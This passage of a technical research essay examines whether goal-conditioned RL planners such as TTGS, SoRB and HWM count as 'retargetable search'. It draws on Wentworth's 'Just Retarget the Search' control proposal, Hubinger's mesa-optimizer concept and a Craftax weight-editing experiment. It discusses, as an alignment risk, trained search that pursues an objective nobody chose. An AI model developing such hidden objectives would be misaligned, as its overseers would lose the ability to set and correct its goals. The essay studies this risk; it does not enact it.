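Retargetability also needs a definition, because anyone can give a system a new goal by replacing the whole system. One option is to require that a small change to the implementation be enough to change the goal. The limit on that change has to cover computing time as well as the length of the instructions, since "retrain the network on the new goal" is a short instruction that can take long to carry out.

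These definitions differ in how they classify a system that behaves exactly like a planner but does not plan. In the five-node graph from the first section, the shortest route from S to G is S, A, B, C, G. Someone could run Dijkstra's algorithm for every start and goal and store the next node of each route in a table. An agent that looks up its next move in the table follows the same routes as one that runs the algorithm.

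| Requirement | Dijkstra's algorithm | Table of its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for plans that score high on an explicit objective | Yes | No |
| Accepts many goals and gives plans that achieve them | Yes | Yes |
| Pursues another destination after a change of input | Yes | Yes |
| Pursues a new kind of goal after a small edit | Sometimes | Rarely |

If the user now wants a route to G that avoids B, we can delete B from the graph and run Dijkstra's algorithm again. The table still sends the agent from A to B, and correcting it requires a search for new routes. This is easy with five nodes, but for the 4,000 states that Test-Time Graph Search (TTGS) uses, the table would have nearly 16 million entries. If half of the states were on each side of a doorway, closing the doorway would affect about 8 million start-goal pairs.

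The table and the search behave differently only when someone edits the system in a way its input doesn't allow for. If the table also had an entry for every combination of destination and forbidden node, it would match the search again. A large enough table can therefore cover any fixed list of goals, so no test of inputs and outputs on that list can distinguish it from the search. Hubinger's definition distinguishes them by their internal structure, and the small-edit test distinguishes them by how they respond to changes nobody prepared for.

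A goal-conditioned policy network is hard to classify. It's too small to store a separate answer for every pair of states, so it must generalize in some way, but its actions don't reveal whether it compares routes internally.

### The eight cases side by side

The table applies five tests to the eight main cases. A search that runs once at the start of an episode counts as comparing alternatives "when acting". The last column concerns distant goals, since most of the base policies can reach nearby ones without help.

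| Case | Goal is a separate input | Compares alternatives when acting | Goals it accepts | New goal needs no new heuristic | Competence disappears without the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoRB | Yes | Yes, paths in a graph | Any observation | Yes | Mostly |
| LEAP | Yes | Yes, sequences of subgoals | Any image or robot state | Yes | Partly; a policy trained for longer trips came second |
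| ViKiNG | Yes | Yes, places to drive to next | Any place with a photograph and rough coordinates | Yes | Not tested with its own policy |
| QRL | Yes | No | Any state | Yes | No planner to remove |
| HIQL | Yes | No | Any state | Yes | No planner to remove |
| TTGS | Yes | Yes, paths in a graph | Any state | Yes | Depends on the base policy |
| BGP | Yes | Yes, paths in a graph | Any state | Yes, but it must recompute the edge costs | Unclear, because its policy also trained differently |
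| HWM | Yes | Yes, at two levels | Any image | Yes | Yes; it has no policy that could act without a search |

Every case passes the tests in the second and fifth columns, including the two without a planner. In this sense, retargetability comes from goal-conditioned training, with or without a planner. A planner does add the comparison of alternatives, which Hubinger's definition requires but Wentworth's doesn't.

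Every goal in the column on accepted goals has the form "be in this state", although a maze dataset may contain a million states and any of them can be a goal. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a post from 2022, Wentworth illustrates what he means by retargetable search with a colleague's job, which included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, writing public explanations of grant decisions and shipping books abroad before Christmas. Many different states would satisfy goals like these, and some of the goals also restrict how the person may achieve them.

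The final column measures how much an agent's success depends on the planner, not whether any part of the agent searches. In the giant maze, GCIQL's point agent depends entirely on TTGS, while OTA's humanoid does well without it. When TTGS is added, though, Dijkstra's algorithm performs a search in both. OTA's high score without a planner might come from reacting well to each situation or from comparing routes internally, and we can't tell which from a success rate.

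### Changing the goal by editing the graph

The best argument for the planner is that people can find the search, read its output and change it. This let Opryshko and colleagues swap the distance estimate and trace many failures to the policy rather than the plan. A person can also reject a bad route before the agent starts moving.

The same access allows goals that the policy can't take as an input:

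- **Any of several destinations:** add an artificial node, give each acceptable state an edge of length zero to it, and search for the artificial node. Dijkstra's algorithm will find the closest destination.
- **Stops in a fixed order:** run one search for each leg of the trip and join the routes.
- **Ground to avoid where possible:** raise the cost of edges that cross it.
- **A forbidden state:** delete the node.

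Branch-aware Graph Planning (BGP) works in much the same way as the third of these edits, with a cost for risk. That cost contributed more than any other part of the method to its success in the teleport maze, so changing the costs alone can greatly change what the agent does. However, the experiments described so far didn't test goals of the form "reach X but avoid Y", and deleting a node is less reliable than it looks.

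Deleting B from the five-node graph leaves the route S, A, C, G, which is 120 steps long instead of 95. The hop from A to C is estimated at 70 steps, while going through B takes 45. Once the agent is at A, the planner gives the policy C as a subgoal. The deletion doesn't affect the policy, which has learned to reach C quickly, so the agent will probably walk through B.

If the planner rejects hops longer than 30 steps, as one like SoRB might, deleting B leaves no route. SoRB then gives the policy the final goal, G, and nothing keeps the agent from entering B on the way. TTGS would keep the long hop but penalize it heavily, which leads back to the problem at A.

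A more careful edit would also delete the hops that are likely to pass through B. For a hop from u to v, the detour through B is

Δ = d(u, B) + d(B, v) - d(u, v).

If Δ is zero or negative, going through B is at least as short as the estimated direct trip. For the hop from A to C, Δ is 20 + 25 - 70 = -25, so this rule removes the hop. The planner should then stop and report that it found no route, which also requires changing SoRB's fallback. If B is a region rather than a single state, the rule has to apply to every stored state in B.

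The agent's path can be unsafe even when every node on the route is safe, because TTGS skips ahead to the farthest node within T steps. If T is 48 and the route curves around a forbidden area with a node every 12 steps, the policy may receive the fourth node and cut straight across the area. Lowering T would keep the agent closer to the route but make it succeed somewhat less often.

Searching with a world model lets a planner check the states between subgoals as well as the subgoals themselves. HWM's lower search predicts the state after each short step, so a planner could add a penalty for every predicted state that is too close to Y. This depends on accurate predictions and a good measure of closeness. Straight-line distance in a latent space can be a poor measure, as in the example of the agent on the wrong side of the block.

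A policy without a planner could learn to avoid forbidden areas if it were trained with a second input that specifies them. This would add only one new kind of goal, and researchers would have to anticipate it and retrain the network. With a planner, someone can try a new kind of goal as soon as it comes up, without retraining.

### What a handwritten search can't show

Much of the interest in retargetable search concerns whether training will produce it by itself. Wentworth expects that it will, because training favors compact solutions, and one general search that can call itself on subproblems is more compact than a separate procedure for every goal. The planners are not evidence for or against this prediction, because people wrote their search algorithms, Dijkstra's algorithm and the cross-entropy method. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights during training, produced only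 the distances and policies.

TTGS contains an optimizer but is not evidence of a mesa-optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues use those terms. Adding TTGS to a policy may make it harder to study how the policy itself works. If the combined agent takes a sensible detour, the detour comes from the planner, so an observer can't tell whether the policy could have found it internally.

The planners are also mostly limited to recombining what the recordings contain. A graph planner can propose only recorded states, and its routes are useful only if the policy has learned to get from each state to the next. HWM can construct new action sequences, but only from macro-actions within the range seen in training. These limits don't disqualify the planners, because Wentworth doesn't require a general search to solve every problem.

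A failed attempt doesn't necessarily mean the search failed either, since Wentworth's definition excludes carrying out the plan. TTGS may have found a good route in many of the attempts where GCIQL's humanoid failed. But if a good route has to be one this agent can follow, the planner needs distances that reflect the policy's abilities, and GCIQL's value function evidently reflects those abilities poorly.

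### Do heuristics have to change with the goal?

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes a way of controlling advanced AI systems that he calls "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that the system has an internal concept of something people would want it to aim for, such as what its user intends, and that training has produced a general-purpose internal search. Researchers would find both inside the network and set the search's target to that concept. With a planner like TTGS, finding the search is trivial.

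In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the systems we care about will contain such a search. He argued that search takes more compute than heuristics, and that training selects strongly for efficiency. A model that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is generating those plans, and giving the search a new goal may not help if none of them suits it.

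Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to be brute force, and that A* uses a heuristic to avoid considering most plans. Rohin Shah answered that this makes retargeting harder, because one would have to replace the heuristic along with the goal. He thinks A* heuristics are extremely specific to their setting and goal, and expects them to be even more specific in more powerful systems.

Wentworth's answer was relaxation, which drops some of a problem's constraints and uses the solution of the easier problem as an estimate. If you ignore a maze's walls, the shortest route between any two points is a straight line, and the length of that line is a heuristic for any start and goal in the real maze. He expects other heuristics to carry over between goals as well, because the same few constraints tend to matter for many goals.

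Another commenter objected with the example of Stockfish, a chess program. Its search would work for other goals, but it owes much of its strength to specialized estimates of which moves are likely to win. If someone asked it to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has, those estimates would be useless, along with its table of solved endgames. Finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably take a separate learning process. The commenter expects such heuristics to multiply the speed of a search, so a general method would fall far behind a specialized one. (The particular goal is too easy, since a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain another. Keeping all eight for 40 moves would make the same point.)

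One participant accepted that most training would favor specialized methods, but argued that the resulting systems wouldn't be the general ones that pose most of the risk. Another thought a retargeted system could pursue its new goal inefficiently and still do well enough if it faced only weak competition from unmodified systems. By then they largely agreed that a new goal has some disadvantage, and disagreed mainly about competition.

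A learned distance V(s, g) partly answers the chess objection, because the separate learning has already happened. Hindsight relabelling trains the function on a huge number of goals at once, so changing the destination only requires changing g. This also applies to methods that choose from a short list of candidates, as Rohin Shah describes. In the diffusion method of Haramati and colleagues, the network that generates candidate subgoals takes the goal as an input, so a new goal changes both the candidates and the choice among them.

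The function extends to some goals outside its training. If any state in a set G is acceptable, the distance to the set is

d(s, G) = min over g in G of d(s, g),

which holds exactly when outcomes are certain and the individual distances are correct. A planner with 4,000 stored states could check all of them against a condition such as "the drawer is open" and take the closest match.

For "reach G but avoid B", the ordinary distance to G still works as a heuristic because it is the shortest distance in a relaxed version of the problem where B is allowed. Forbidding a state can lengthen the shortest route but never shorten it. The table gives the true distances in the five-node graph before and after B is deleted.

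| Node | Distance to G with B allowed | Distance to G with B forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| S | 95 | 120 |
| A | 75 | 100 |
| C | 30 | 30 |

The old distance never exceeds the length of the shortest permitted route, so A* with the old distance as its heuristic is still guaranteed to find that route. A real learned distance may overestimate, and then the guarantee fails. The old distance can also be a poor heuristic when the permitted route is much longer than it, because it keeps directing the search toward the forbidden area.

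Keeping eight pawns for 40 moves can't be measured as the distance to a single state, because success depends on everything that happens along the way and on an opponent who is trying to prevent it. A similar task in a maze might be to visit as many rooms as possible in 500 steps. Distances between rooms would still help a planner plan a tour, but no single V(s, g) estimates how many more rooms the agent can visit, so someone would have to write a different search or train a new function.

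The maze results favor Wentworth's view. TTGS did nearly as well in mazes with straight-line distance, which requires no learning about any goal, as with the learned distance. But a maze is the standard example of relaxation, and nearly every goal in it requires the same kind of behavior. In the Push-T task, most failures of planning with the distance Bai and Xiong trained came after the agent had touched the block. So a heuristic that takes the goal as an input can still be good for one part of a task and poor for the next.

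The trained head for HWM was much faster than the upper search and no less successful, which fits Rohin Shah's view of efficiency. But the head still accepts any goal image, so in this case the faster method can still be given a new destination. Replacing the upper search does remove the objective it minimizes, where someone could have added a penalty for entering a forbidden area.

### Fixed goals and goals supplied later

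A planner is a function of a state and a goal, Search(s, g). Fixing the goal gives a function of the state alone, Search_g(s). Both use the same algorithm, but only the second has a particular objective. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-objective" for a trained system's own objective, which may differ from the objective used in training. A planner has no such objective to compare with the training objective until it is given a goal.

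Rohin Shah made a similar distinction between two designs in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. In the first, the AI system contains a search routine, and other parts of the system formulate subgoals, turn them into search problems and act on the results. In the second, the whole system is a search with one goal built into its weights. He had assumed that Wentworth meant the second design, and he saw no reason why training would produce a general search in that case. If the goal never changes, training could fill the system with heuristics that work only for that goal.

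Wentworth had roughly the search routine in mind. Rohin Shah then asked how retargeting would work, since some other part of the system decides what the routine should search for. Wentworth answered that only the outermost call, the search for the final goal, would be changed. The searches it starts for subproblems should keep working as before. Shah found this design plausible and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail on it, though he still expected search to play a smaller role in trained systems.

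HWM shows why the outermost call matters. If someone changed the lower search's target, the agent would pursue the new target only until the next round of planning, when the upper search would supply another subgoal toward the original goal. Changing the upper search's goal image redirects both levels for as long as the new image stays in place.

FF-JEPA comes closer to a system with a built-in goal. Its lower search accepts any target, but its subgoal network always leads to the same block position, so a user can't retarget the whole system by changing an input. They could remove the subgoal network and give the lower search a goal directly, but FF-JEPA needs that network for distant goals, which a one-level search of this kind rarely reaches.

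Every planner in the comparison table receives its outermost goal from a person. These planners are therefore clear examples of search that accepts goals, but poor models of the danger Hubinger and colleagues describe, in which training produces a search with an objective nobody chose. If an agent used such a planner as a routine and set the goals itself, we would have to ask whether training had given the agent such an objective.

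Another commenter noted that Wentworth's proposal also applies when programmers write the search. The programmers would look through the learned world model and mark concepts as good or bad by hand. One open problem the commenter lists is that some concepts stop making sense in unusual cases, which an AI may reach by considering inventive plans. Wormholes are a small example of the same problem. Programmers can set the goal of a graph search exactly, but the search will still favor routes through pairs of states whose learned distance is wrong.

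### Retargeting a trained agent in Craftax

The blog post *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to retarget an agent with no handwritten planner. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps in Craftax, a two-dimensional game that resembles Minecraft. It earned rewards for increasingly difficult achievements that required it to gather resources, craft tools and fight monsters. The researchers chose the game because it might encourage long-term reasoning that could serve different goals.

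The researchers first looked for a representation of the agent's current goal. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity, to predict which of several intermediate goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the game observation. The researchers also tried to steer the agent toward other goals by adding the directions the probes had found to the network's internal activity, but this didn't work.

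They conclude that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals internally. The probe comparison is weak evidence for this because the observation usually made the next sensible action obvious, so probing the network's activity could add little. A linear probe can also miss information that the network stores nonlinearly. The failed steering is stronger evidence, though it could also miss information stored this way.

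The other approach was to change the weights. The researchers trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows. During this training they penalized large changes to the weights. They copied the most-changed weights from each new agent into the original and measured the result over 1,000 episodes. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough to make the original agent as good at the new task as the retrained one.

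This retargets the agent with a very small edit, but finding the edit took a new round of training for each goal, so it fails a definition that limits computing time as well as the size of the change. The edits also seemed to involve weights tied to particular goals rather than a shared set that could take any goal. The researchers suspect that copying the weights strengthened existing habits, such as those useful for gathering coal, and they call the evidence about goal-related weights inconclusive. They think the agent has goal-dependent reflexes that are at least partly retargetable, but no retargetable long-horizon reasoning.

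Some goal-conditioned policies behave similarly. GCIQL's point agent, for example, manages short trips but needs TTGS for long ones. For such a policy, the planner supplies the retargetable long-range reasoning that the researchers looked for in Craftax and didn't find. But they were looking for it inside a trained network, and a handwritten planner is outside the network.

Their result doesn't rule out learned search in other agents. *Searching for Goals* cites work on a different agent, also trained without a world model, that turned out to plan internally by searching forwards from its position and backwards from its target. That agent's environment made it infeasible to test whether the search could take other goals. A goal-conditioned policy that succeeds over long distances without a planner, such as OTA's humanoid, would avoid this difficulty because it already takes the goal as an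 input. If it searches internally, its activity might contain information about places on the route well before the agent reaches them. A probe for those places would have to beat one given only the current state and the goal, which the probes in Craftax failed to do.
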